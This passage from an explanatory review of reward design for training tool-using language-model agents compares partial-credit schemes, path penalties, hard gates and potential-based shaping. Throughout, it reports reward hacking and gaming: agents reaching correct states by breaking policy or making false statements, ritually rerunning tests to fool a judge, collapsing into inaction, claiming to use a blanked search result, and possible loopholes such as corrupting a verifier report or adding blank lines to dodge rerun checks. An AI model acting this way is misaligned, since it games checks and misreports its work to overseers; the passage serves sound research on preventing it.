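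Liu compared the two versions on 500 queries from real use, before a final stage of training on regulatory compliance.

| Reward | Tool-call errors | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 15% | 88% |
| Sum | 22% | 80% |
| Success or failure only | 21% | 82% |

The sum did no better than a reward with no partial credit. This is the most direct comparison of a sum and a product among these studies, although Liu reports no repeated training runs and the test queries are private.

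The product covers only the correctness term. The total reward is still a sum:

total = format + correctness + efficiency + compliance

Format is worth 1, and efficiency is worth 1 for a run of the ideal length and less for a longer run. An agent that makes the ideal number of well-formed calls, all to real but irrelevant tools, scores 2 even though its correctness is 0. An honest agent that takes six calls on a four-call task loses half its efficiency credit, so it needs a correctness above 0.5 to score higher.

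As published, the efficiency formula also rewards stopping early:

efficiency = max(0, 1 − (calls made − ideal calls) / ideal calls)

One useless call on a four-call task gives an efficiency of 1.75 and a total of 2.75, close to the 3 for a perfect run. Liu gives the range of efficiency as 0 to 1, so the actual code probably has a cap. Completion rose during training, so the agent evidently didn't settle on this shortcut. Multiplying efficiency by correctness would remove the shortcut, because a fast run that achieved nothing would get no efficiency reward.

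The compliance term is normally 0, but drops to −10 if an attempt breaks a regulatory rule, such as by promising a return on an investment. This puts every violation below every compliant attempt, but it can also shrink the differences between compliant attempts. Suppose seven attempts in a group score about 2.5 and one violation scores −7.5. Training divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is about 3.3, so a correctness difference of 0.4 between two compliant attempts shrinks to 0.12. This effect became rarer as training went on, with violations in fewer than 3% of attempts after 1,000 steps.

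### What finer scoring achieved

Without partial credit, 38% of the training tasks in Chen and colleagues' study had no variation in reward. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on new tasks from 20.1% to 26.4% when tools were failing, and left it unchanged when they weren't. But training also used a prompt with advice on recovering from errors and a schedule of increasingly difficult failures. Chen and colleagues didn't test the partial credit separately, and they trained each model only once.

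*ProCredit* has better evidence, with three training runs per method on AppWorld's simulated personal apps. For the 4-billion-parameter model, its checks found differences in progress in 54.9% of the groups with no successful attempt. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the figure was 38.6%. The table gives the share of test tasks completed.

| Reward | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
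| Success or failure only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Final progress added to the episode's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress also credited to the turn that made it | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |

Most of the gain came from crediting the right turn, and adding progress to the final score made little difference. The advantage over the best method without partial credit shrank from 4.1 percentage points for the smallest model to 0.2 for the largest. This is consistent with larger models failing less often and leaving fewer groups without a signal.

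Even discounting, a gentle way to favour short episodes, can teach an agent to skip necessary work. When Ma and colleagues applied a discount of 0.95 per turn, the 9-billion-parameter model's completion rate fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. On hard tasks, the average run fell from 31.2 turns to 24.1 and the success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%.

#### Counting checks without a completion bonus

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use finer scoring to train a 122-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks. The reward is the number of passing checks divided by 20, with no bonus for finishing. The median task has four checks, so a complete solution earns 0.2, only 0.05 more than one that fails a single check.

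A run with all-or-nothing rewards raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 43.8% to 47.2%. Two runs with the finer reward started from a better version of the model, at 49.4%, and reached 59.9% and 64.0%. The all-or-nothing run also used different tasks and training methods, and Yang and colleagues say they have no comparison that isolates the effect of the reward. The results also depended on the training method. With the same finer reward and the same tasks, a method based on group averages scored 51.7% at both checkpoints tested, after 10 and 20 steps. The successful method, which trains a second network to predict the final score, had reached 56.2% by step 10.

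Rewarding an agent for each check it passes can encourage it to keep going. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, episodes grew out of control as the agent tried to pass more checks. In the main run, the average number of turns rose from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. Every weak check also lets the agent collect reward it hasn't earned, so Yang and colleagues reject tasks whose verifiers are too weak to confirm that the goal was met.

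Their fallback rule leaves a possible loophole. If the report on individual checks is missing or unreadable, a solved task earns 1 instead of its normal reward, which is 0.2 for a median task. The verifier runs in the same environment as the agent, with no protection against tampering, so an agent could in principle solve a median task and then corrupt the report to gain an extra 0.8. Yang and colleagues don't report any agent doing this. Using the task's usual number of checks when the count is missing would remove the incentive.

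### Choosing a sum, a product or a gate

The designs differ most in how strongly they favour finishing. The table compares two strategies: a cautious one that does about 60% of a task and never finishes, and a risky one that either finishes or achieves nothing useful. The last column gives the success rate above which the risky strategy earns more, assuming short runs without repetition, an efficiency cap of 1 for *ToolRLA*, and a task with ten checks for *T1*. In the Atlassian row, the cautious agent creates the Jira sub-task perfectly and ignores the page.

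| Reward | Cautious strategy | Risky strategy, finished | Risky strategy, failed | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUA-RL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Bench2Robust | 0.18 | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| ProCredit | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 20% |
| Atlassian study | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| ToolRLA | 2.6 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| T1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |

A sum is the safer choice when the parts are useful separately, as with the three alarms, and the agent can't collect the same credit twice. It should include a completion bonus large enough to outweigh the penalties and risk of continuing. Agents usually start learning fastest with a sum because most attempts get different scores. But *ProCredit* found no difference in progress in 45% of the smallest model's groups without a success, so a sum can't help with every hard task.

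Multiplying the scores for each part is safer when one part is worthless without the others, such as accurate parameters sent to the wrong tool. Training is slower at first, because a single zero hides improvements in every other part. Even after training on examples, 55% of attempts had a correctness score of zero at the start of Liu's reinforcement learning, falling to 22% by the end. Developers can reduce the problem by giving small positive scores for minor errors and reserving zero for errors that make the rest useless.

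A strict gate is safer when a partly finished result could do harm or when an agent could easily fake the intermediate steps. An agent that refunds the wrong customer shouldn't earn credit for getting the amount right. Gates are the slowest to learn from, and each added condition lowers the success rate further, as did the requirement that Zhao and colleagues dropped. Gates therefore depend on a model that already succeeds sometimes, either because it was trained on examples or because the tasks were chosen to be easier.

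## Penalising actions taken before their preconditions: the RLVP experiments

A verifier that reads only the final state can't reward an identity check, as in the refund example in the opening section. Often the outcome reward discourages the check. Suppose every simulated customer is genuine, but 10% of them hang up when the agent asks security questions. Asking the questions then lowers the agent's refund completion rate from 100% to 90%, so training removes the check.

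A developer can sometimes repair this by making the outcome depend on the check. Suppose a fraction f of the callers are impostors, whom the agent should refuse. Skipping the check then succeeds with probability 1 − f, while checking succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − f) + f, which is higher only when impostors make up more than about 9% of callers. This repair doesn't work for every prerequisite. If an agent must confirm the local time before phoning someone, so that it never calls at night, the check has no effect on whether the call achieves its purpose.

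### Successes that break the rules

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call an episode a *corrupt success* if it reaches the correct final state by violating procedure. They counted such episodes on tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with four attempts at each task. A judge model read each transcript alongside the company policy and checked six conditions. The agent's actions had to follow the policy, and its statements about the policy, the data and its own actions had to be true. It also had to respect the user's stated wishes and answer every question. An episode that reached the correct final state still counted as a success only if it met all six conditions.

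| | Ordinary success | Success with all six conditions | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The stricter count reverses the order of Kimi and Mistral in retail. It also lowers the share of retail tasks that GPT-5 completed on all four attempts from 58% to 24%.

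Skipped prerequisites account for only part of this. In the airline tasks, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model, and some were forbidden outright rather than premature. False statements about policy or data were at least as common. The judge was GPT-5, one of the models under test, but Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt airline successes themselves and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. They had no way to catch violations the judge had missed through this review.

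*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports similar omissions in episodes with perfect scores on the successor benchmark, tau2-bench. In 11 instances the agent wrote out a calculation instead of calling the required calculator. One of these sums, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct, so the omission left no error in the final state. A much more frequent violation was combining text for the user with a tool call in the same message. This accounted for 449 of 723 instances and rarely does any harm. Penalising every violation equally would therefore mostly train the agent in message formatting.

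### How RLVP scores an action

RLVP, a training method published in July 2026, rewards an agent for the path it takes as well as for the outcome. Its motivating case is an agent that makes phone calls for a person and must, for instance, complete an authentication step or stop redialling someone who doesn't answer. A simpler example is the rule that a file-editing agent must read a file before overwriting it.

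1. Before each tool call runs, a rule engine (an ordinary program, not a language model) reads the proposed call and the current state, including the list of files the agent has read.
2. If the call would overwrite an unread file, the engine puts a penalty on the tokens of that call. The call still runs.
3. If the agent reads the file first, the engine puts a *fulfilment credit*, a small positive reward, on the call that meets the precondition.
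4. When the episode ends, the verifier assigns the outcome reward as usual.
5. The training algorithm normalises the penalties and credits on their own scale, separately from the outcome, and then combines the two.

The engine has to check the state before the action. If it checked only at the end of the episode, an agent that overwrote the file and then read it would seem to have complied.

Because the penalty applies to only one call, it doesn't discourage the other actions in a good episode. When the RLVP researchers instead added the same rule rewards to the episode's total, training took twice as many episodes to reach the same success rate. Separate normalisation avoids the problem in Liu's reward, where one large compliance penalty could hide the differences between compliant attempts.

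### When every attempt fails

Let O be the outcome reward, Φ the score for the path and β the weight on that score, so that the total reward is R = O + βΦ. Across a group of attempts at one task, the variance of the reward is

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every attempt in a group fails, O is the same for all of them, so both terms that contain it are zero and only β² Var(Φ) remains. The group can still train the model, but only if the attempts differ in how well they followed the rules.

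If each violation counts −1 and β is 0.1, four failed attempts with 3, 1, 0 and 0 violations get rewards of −0.3, −0.1, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average gives advantages of −0.2, 0, +0.1 and +0.1, whereas the outcome alone would have given four advantages of zero. If the training algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, β cancels and the advantages become −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82, so a tiny β wouldn't reduce the rule's effect on these advantages.

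The decomposition measures how much signal there is, but not whether that signal would train the agent toward useful behaviour. For example, the two attempts without violations may be the two that did nothing.

The covariance term matters in groups with some successes, because an attempt that finishes the task usually takes more actions and so has more chances to break a rule. Suppose two attempts succeed with two violations each while two others do nothing. With β at 0.1, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, and training favours the successes. Raising β to 0.6 changes the rewards to −0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0, so training favours doing nothing.

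The RLVP researchers argue that penalties supply this variance more reliably than credit for progress, because an untrained agent breaks rules from the first episode but may never make measurable progress. In two-thirds of the 48 SWE-bench software repairs they examined, only one test was failing, so the share of tests repaired gave no information beyond the outcome. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model repaired no tests in 156 attempts. That result depends on the task, though, since *ProCredit* often did find differences in progress among failed attempts. The RLVP researchers also found that progress credit helped with proofs of algebra theorems, where a 4-billion-parameter model reached 90% success in 4.4 rounds of training on average, compared with 7.0 for outcome reward alone. They ran five seeds (independent repeats) of each because an earlier pilot had shown a 2.4-fold speed-up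 that reversed when they repeated it.

### Fewer violations, but not more successes

The main test of the penalties used command-line tasks from TerminalBench, with a 4-billion-parameter model and five seeds.

| | RLVP | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by 82%, and the last row rules out the possibility that the agent had stopped acting. Violations per productive action fell from about 0.9 to about 0.05. The agent took three times as many productive actions but did not succeed more often. The researchers treat the two success rates as equal, which is reasonable for rates so close to zero, though the rate fell slightly. Some of the extra actions may be the ritual compliance that the next section examines.

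An experiment on software repair shows an even sharper separation between conduct and results. An 8-billion-parameter model solved essentially none of the tasks, so the outcome reward provided no useful training signal, and the agent trained on it stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With credits for running tests and making edits, and penalties for untested edits and for repeating a failed command, productive actions rose to 6.5 in one seed and 11.4 in the other. That rise is partly circular as evidence of better conduct, since the reward directly credited those actions. Untested edits and repeated errors also fell almost to zero, which is better evidence, but the agent still repaired nothing.

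#### Chains of file operations

The controlled tasks let the researchers adjust the difficulty. In one family, the agent had to complete four file operations in a row, which the untrained 4-billion-parameter model managed about 8% of the time. The rules penalised overwriting an unread file and submitting an untested change. With outcome reward alone, 65% of updates came from groups in which every attempt failed with the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. DAPO, a method that discards such groups and samples new ones, reduced that share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many episodes as it used. The path reward reduced it to 8% with no extra sampling.

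Removing the fulfilment credit led to more of these dead updates and a lower final success rate. Keeping the path reward on after the agent had learned the rules also hurt performance, because the agent lengthened episodes with unnecessary steps to comply with them. Phasing the reward out preserved the final success rate.

#### A precondition the agent never discovers

In another controlled task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the write reported success but changed nothing. The base model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt.

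Every method that relied on reward alone ended at zero success. This included the method with fulfilment credits, because the agent never read the file and so never earned the credit for reading it. A single demonstration of the correct sequence then raised success on new tasks to 100%.

### The inaction trap

The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems under five different process rewards, with three seeds for each. One penalised every proof step that produced an error and gave no reward for correct steps or finished proofs. Success fell to zero on all three seeds. The easiest way to avoid errors is to attempt nothing, so this is a clear case of the inaction trap. When they added a credit to the penalty, two seeds still collapsed and one reached full success. No seed collapsed under the three rewards without a penalty, even though one of them rewarded any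 valid step and was easy to game.

This penalty was used on its own, and it was also badly chosen. Failed steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, unlike skipping an identity check, which an agent never needs to do to issue a refund.

On airline tasks from tau-bench, general rules of good conduct led to the same collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model. An agent can obey "confirm before calling" by never making the risky call. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, avoided the collapse when the researchers phased them out early, but they didn't beat the outcome reward either. Over 20 rounds, outcome reward alone raised the average training reward from 0.09 to 0.50, while a version with policy rules raised it from 0.10 to 0.35. Working out which permitted change the customer wanted remained difficult, and rules about procedure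 don't cover that choice.

### Four design rules, tried on a refund

The researchers draw four rules from these experiments. Applied to the refund agent, they come out as follows.

A penalty should target something verifiable and outcome-neutral. A refund without an earlier successful call to the identity tool qualifies, because the log shows whether the call succeeded and a proper refund never requires skipping it. A limit of three account lookups would be just as easy to verify, but a complicated case might need a fourth. Neutrality explains why the outcome can't teach the rule, but it doesn't make a penalty safe. The collapse on the airline tasks came from general rules that the researchers described as unrelated to the reward.

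Training should keep the outcome reward. In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 20% of refunds whether or not it checks identity, and it currently skips the check in 60% of attempts. The penalty for skipping is 0.4. For simplicity, the table adds the rewards instead of normalising them separately.

| Reward | Attempt with check | Attempt without check | Current average | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
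| Penalty only | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Outcome and penalty | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Outcome, penalty and a credit of 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.2 | +0.02 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, no behaviour scores higher than doing nothing, which scores zero. Adding the outcome reward makes a careful attempt the best choice, but the agent's current mix of careful and careless attempts still averages below zero. Training can then end in either careful work or idleness, depending on which the agent learns first. Chen and Li give a similar account of models that stop attempting hard problems.

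**The penalty should be paired with a fulfilment credit.** In the last row, a credit of 0.15 lifts the current average above zero, so the agent has no reason to withdraw while it is still learning. The credit must be small and given only once per refund, because an agent that checks identity and then hangs up still receives 0.15. If it could receive the credit three times, it would get more than the average for an honest refund.

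**The compliant action should be reachable and the target hard to game.** If the agent checks identity in 1% of attempts, only 8% of groups of eight contain an example to reinforce. If it never checks, none do, and the developer needs to supply a demonstration. A judge that looks for the sentence "I have verified your identity" rewards the agent for writing it, whether or not the agent checked. The researchers tested a milder version of this mistake in a consumer-service task, using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge its own conduct. The model found every violation, and 94% of those it flagged were real, yet training on its labels left violations at about 0.94 per episode and success at zero. Training with the rule engine reduced violations to 0.38 per episode. Success averaged 0.33 over three seeds with a spread of 0.47, which would fit one run that succeeded and two that failed, so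 the rule engine was better but hardly reliable.

It is unclear how far these results extend to stronger agents. At a success rate near 10%, many groups contain no successes, so the penalty does not compete with a reward for success. An agent that succeeds often will have more groups in which violations and successes occur together, where the size of the penalty matters most. The researchers also wrote most of their rules by hand. In the file tasks, three generic rules derived from tool labels such as "observe" and "verify" worked almost as well, but those environments were tidy. The researchers did not train on live phone calls, the setting that motivated the method. They work partly at a company that builds such agents, which gives them a commercial interest in the result.

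### Penalising repeats instead of writing rules

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, use no hand-written rules. They keep the task reward and subtract a fixed amount whenever the environment returns an observation that the agent has already received in the same episode. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, agents would repeat an impossible action until they ran out of steps. Every failed action there returns the same message, so an agent that makes ten failed calls is penalised for nine of them, even if each fails for a different reason. Dupty and colleagues report higher success and fewer invalid actions than earlier methods, in ALFWorld and on a simulated shopping site.

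The method works only if the environment already rejects the premature action, and always with the same message. If the error message names the file or the item, every new mistake produces a new observation and incurs no penalty. A refund issued without an identity check is not penalised either, because it succeeds and returns a new confirmation. The penalty can also fall on careful work, since a programmer who reruns a test after an unsuccessful edit may well see the same failure message twice.

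### Withholding the action instead

A *hard gate* blocks the premature action. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put four gates in front of the tools in tau2-bench's airline tasks. Each is a short program that reads the proposed call and the database, then either lets the call run or rejects it and returns a reason. Before they added the gates, 78% of observed failures were silent, meaning the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

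With the gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the gate that blocked ineligible cancellations, which was right all 161 times it fired. That gate enforces a condition on the booking, while the gate closest to checking for a skipped prerequisite, which required the agent to read a record before changing it, contributed little on these tasks. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The agent would learn bad habits from a path penalty with that error rate but could still complete the task, whereas a gate that is wrong so often stops legitimate work outright.

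Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested two ways of enforcing the identity check on simulated banking tasks. In one, code divided the conversation into phases and was supposed to allow account changes only after the verification phase. In the other, the tools that change accounts could not run without a recorded verification.

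| | Unauthorised changes | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| Gate on the phase | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Gate on the tool call | 0 of 467 | 49.0% |

The phase gate failed because the system had to infer which phase the conversation was in, and a wrong inference let the agent past the gate. The gate also restricted the tools available in each phase, which probably explains much of the drop in success. The gate on the tool call depended only on whether the verification had happened.

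Both studies used their gates at run time, without training. In training, a hard gate would change what an agent can learn from outcome reward. If the refund tool rejects every request without an identity check, the agent that skips the check goes from completing all its refunds to completing none, while the agent that performs it still completes 90%. The check now affects the outcome, so terminal reward alone is enough to favour it. But the agent has to be able to see the rejection. The protected file in the RLVP experiments also had a hard gate, which reported success while doing nothing, and no agent learned from reward how to get past it.

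A visible gate still has the same weakness as the completion auditor. The agent can use one turn to request the refund first, read the rejection and only then check identity. A small path penalty on the rejected request would discourage this, so the two defences work better together than either does alone.

### Whether a rejected call counts as a step

How much that lost turn matters depends on a detail of the environment's code. *CyberSecurity_OWASP*, by Humanlearning, describes a hackathon project that illustrates the problem, although it reports no training results. The project uses OpenEnv, a framework for building training environments, and the agent has to find and repair an access-control flaw in a small web application. Submitting a diagnosis moves the episode from a "discover" phase to a "patch" phase, and the agent can't edit files until then. The environment therefore doesn't have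 to infer the phase as the banking system did.

Humanlearning's build instructions in *AGENTS.md* require the environment to check that a call is valid and allowed in the current phase, then advance the step counter, then run the tool. The limit is 40 steps. The instructions don't specify whether the counter advances when the check fails. If the environment returns an error as soon as the check fails, an attempt to edit a file during the discover phase doesn't count as a step.

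The table compares the two possible orders, with an illustrative cost of 0.01 per counted step.

| Episode | Counter advances before the check | Counter advances after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 valid calls and 5 rejected ones | 17 steps, cost 0.17 | 12 steps, cost 0.12 |
| 40 rejected calls | 40 steps, cost 0.40, episode ends | 0 steps, no cost, episode continues |

Counting calls only after they pass the check is more forgiving of honest mistakes, but it lets an agent make any number of rejected calls without adding to the count. Humanlearning's sample training loop limits the damage by stopping after 40 calls of any kind. The environment's own counter would still be at zero, though, and hidden evaluation runs when the agent submits a fix, so an episode of rejected calls could end without being evaluated. Under the project's scoring, submitting the application unchanged after a worthless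 diagnosis earns at most 5 points for what still works and loses 6 for the flaw, a total of at most −1. An unevaluated episode of rejected calls would score 0 before any other penalty. The project does penalise invalid and repeated actions, but that penalty would have to exceed the difference between these two scores to make the rejected calls the worse option.

Using two counters avoids the conflict. The first counts every call towards the limit, and when the agent reaches that limit, its unfinished work goes to the verifier. The second counts only the calls that ran, and any length penalty is based on that count.

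## Paying for verification steps and getting empty ones

The RLVP experiments gave a fulfilment credit to an agent that read a file before overwriting it. A program can confirm from the log that the agent opened the file, but not that the contents influenced the edit. An agent can therefore get the credit by *ritual checking*, which means performing the visible steps of a check without using the result. Rewarding test runs and searches has the same problem, and a minimum number of tool calls is even easier to meet with empty ones. If a test run is rewarded with 0.05, an agent that sees the test fail and submits anyway gets the same 0.05 as one that repairs the fault.

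### Rerunning the same test

*Lean4AgenticRL* trains agents on software repairs and command-line tasks. The agent explores the task, writes a plan and then carries it out. Another model divides the plan into stages, such as reproducing the bug or verifying the fix, and gives each stage an end condition in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A model also assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Training then combines three levels of reward:

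- The outcome reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the result and −1 if it doesn't.
- The stage reward is 1 if the stage's end condition holds and −1 if it doesn't.
- The tool-call check is −1 for a step that breaks one of six rules and 0 for any other step.

Scripts can check some end conditions, but a language model has to judge those that need interpretation. One such condition requires the agent to repeatedly attempt a fix and try the program again. An agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

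The tool-call check targets this behavior. It flags a command when the agent runs it for the third time in a row, or reruns it within a stage without changing anything in between. The other four rules cover commands that do nothing or only wait, shell commands that print fixed text, scripts that do the same, and steps before the last one that contain no action. Programs apply all six rules, so the agent can't get around them with persuasive text.

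The stage reward counts for half a point in a successful episode and a fifth of a point in a failed one. A flagged step gets −1, or keeps its existing reward if that is lower.

| Step | Stage condition met | Stage condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step, successful episode | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary step, failed episode | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Flagged step, successful episode | −1 | −1 |
| Flagged step, failed episode | −1 | −1.2 |

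Training scores each step by comparing it with the steps that other attempts took in the same stage, but it uses these scores only when no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. In other groups, every step gets only the outcome reward, so an empty verification step receives no extra reward and no penalty of its own.

With these scores, training can still reinforce empty verification steps when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts each spend five steps on a stage. Three don't meet its condition, so their 15 steps get −1.2 each. The fourth runs one test three times, and the judge wrongly passes it. Its second and third runs are flagged and get −1 each, while its other three steps get −0.8 each. The average is −1.12, so even the flagged reruns have an advantage of +0.12. If the other three attempts had met the condition honestly, the average would be −0.82 and the reruns would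 have an advantage of −0.18. The penalty therefore discourages reruns only once honest passes are common. Scoring flagged steps at −1.5 would discourage them in both groups.

The check seems to have worked. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps on software repairs, with and without it. The untrained model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the version without the check 49.4% and the full version 56.0%. Without the check, repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, and the agent filled its context with fixed printouts and repeated reads. It made 18.7% more tool calls than the full version, which showed almost none of this behaviour. The reward directly penalised repeated commands, so the higher success rate is better evidence that the check helped than the drop in repetition. The researchers don't report repeating this comparison.

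Longer training with all three levels raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score to 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 16.1% to 29.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the same two benchmarks, a 27-billion-parameter model that was already strong improved from 83.0% to 84.2% and from 69.6% to 77.3%, respectively. In a shorter comparison on software repairs, the model trained on the outcome alone improved for 15 steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while the model trained with all three levels improved throughout the 30 steps.

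On one hard task, the untrained larger model and the first two versions saved during training all failed, so the outcome reward couldn't distinguish them. The stage reward could, because the share of stages that met their conditions rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The final version solved the task.

The rules may also penalise sensible steps. The check flags rerunning an unreliable test to see whether a failure was a fluke, and it flags waiting for a server to start. An agent could avoid the flags by adding a blank line to the program before each rerun, because the check counts that as a change. The judge might then treat the reruns as several attempts at a fix.

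The researchers used Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, to review 5,912 stage rewards, and it found 4.84% of them wrong. Many of the errors arose because the transcript was too long for the judge to see in full. A low average error rate is less reassuring for training than for scoring honest work, because if the judge wrongly rewards a particular kind of empty verification step, training makes that step more common and the error rate can rise.

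### Why an agent can farm a bonus but not a potential difference

Repeated checks are profitable when each one earns a bonus and nothing takes the bonus back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. The developer assigns every state s (the situation the agent is in) a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might estimate how close the agent is to finishing. A step from state s to state s' then earns an extra

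F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount per step, or 1 if there is no discounting. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls.

Suppose a coding agent can loop through three states. It starts with an edited program, runs the tests, reviews the results, and then makes a trivial edit that returns it to the first state. One developer gives a reward of 0.1 for every test run. Another sets the potential to 0 for "edited", 0.1 for "tested" and 0.2 for "reviewed", with γ = 1.

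| Step | Flat bonus | Potential difference |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests (edited → tested) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Review the results (tested → reviewed) | 0 | +0.1 |
| Make a trivial edit (reviewed → edited) | 0 | −0.2 |
| Whole loop | +0.1 | 0 |

With the flat bonus, ten loops earn a reward of 1, the same as a correct repair. With potential differences, any number of loops earns nothing, because the trivial edit cancels what the agent gained from testing and reviewing. This is still true with discounting. At γ = 0.9, the three steps are worth 0.09, 0.072 and −0.162 when discounted to the start of the loop, which adds up to 0.

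Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in their 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't penalise it for cycling away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding potential differences to the reward leaves the best *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, unchanged. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a short version of the proof. The extra reward lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action that was best before is still best.

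#### The potential at the end

The proof needs care when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra reward over an episode of N steps, from state s₀ to state s_N. All the intermediate potentials cancel, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Of the two potentials, only the final one can affect the choice of actions, because it depends on where the agent stops. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does.

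In the loop, an agent that stops after reviewing the tests keeps 0.2, even if the program is still broken. If one more edit has a 15% chance of fixing the bug and ends the episode in the "edited" state, with potential 0, continuing is worth 0.15, so the agent does better by stopping. Grześ gives a more extreme example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

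Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops fixes this problem. Stopping after the review then incurs a penalty of 0.2, which cancels the earlier gains and makes trying the edit the better choice again. The rule has to cover every ending, including a time limit that cuts the agent off halfway. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another.

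The progress score in *ProCredit* doesn't follow this rule. The agent keeps the credit for acceptance checks that pass at the end, so a cautious strategy that never finishes can beat a risky one.

#### What the theorem can't do

With the final potential at 0 and no discounting, every attempt at a task gets the same total extra reward, −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group average removes it. Potential differences therefore can't provide a learning signal for a group of failed attempts if training gives each episode a single group-relative advantage. They can help only when training assigns credit to individual steps.

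Adding potential differences to the reward can't get an agent to run a check that the outcome reward discourages. If an agent completes more refunds by skipping the identity check, skipping it is still the best policy after the developer adds them. A path penalty or a fulfilment credit can make the check worthwhile because it can change which policy is best.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the potential measures real progress. Suppose a judge model sets the potential and wrongly scores three runs of the same test as a review of the results, raising the potential from 0 to 0.2. If the potential returns to 0 at the end, this error can't make repeating the test the best policy, but the extra reward no longer guides the agent towards real checking. If the agent keeps its final potential, or training reinforces each step only for the immediate rise in potential, the agent gains by repeating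 the test.

The stage rewards in *Lean4AgenticRL* aren't potential differences, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and an agent that fools the judge keeps the stage reward. The paper guards against this by giving that reward a small weight and penalizing known kinds of empty verification steps.

### Testing whether a search result matters

A developer can change the result of a check and see whether the agent responds, instead of listing empty steps to forbid. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with research agents, which answer questions by calling search tools. The paper uses the term *tool-call hacking* for cases where an agent earns a high reward for correct answers and well-formed calls, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. This is harder to notice than a broken program, which usually produces a visible error, because an agent can ignore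 a search result and still answer correctly from memory.

In one test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent whose training rewarded only format and correct answers, wrote that it had found the information and moved on. They say this happened consistently, but they show only one example and give no rate. After they retrained DeepResearcher with more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it found. That imbalance is weaker evidence, because an agent can rely on one tool and still read the results carefully.

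Their remedy gives every retrieved item an identifier. After each search, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the items it will use. Its reward is the average of three parts:

1. **Citation.** A step earns 1 if the statement is well formed, agrees with the citations and refers to real items. Otherwise it earns −1.
2. **Evidence swap.** The software replaces the cited text with something unrelated and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A fall from 90% to 20% earns 0.7. If the agent originally said "not helpful", the software inserts a relevant-looking passage instead and rewards a rise.
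3. **Answer.** Early in training, this part mainly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, according to a judge model. As the agent improves, the weight moves to whether the answer is correct.

An episode with an invalid format scores −1 regardless of the three parts.

The citation part on its own would encourage another empty routine, since an agent could earn the reward by calling every search helpful and citing the first item. The evidence swap gives that agent no reward, because its statement doesn't change when the text does, but the agent still keeps the citation reward. The table shows hypothetical episodes late in training, when nearly all the weight in the third part is on correctness.

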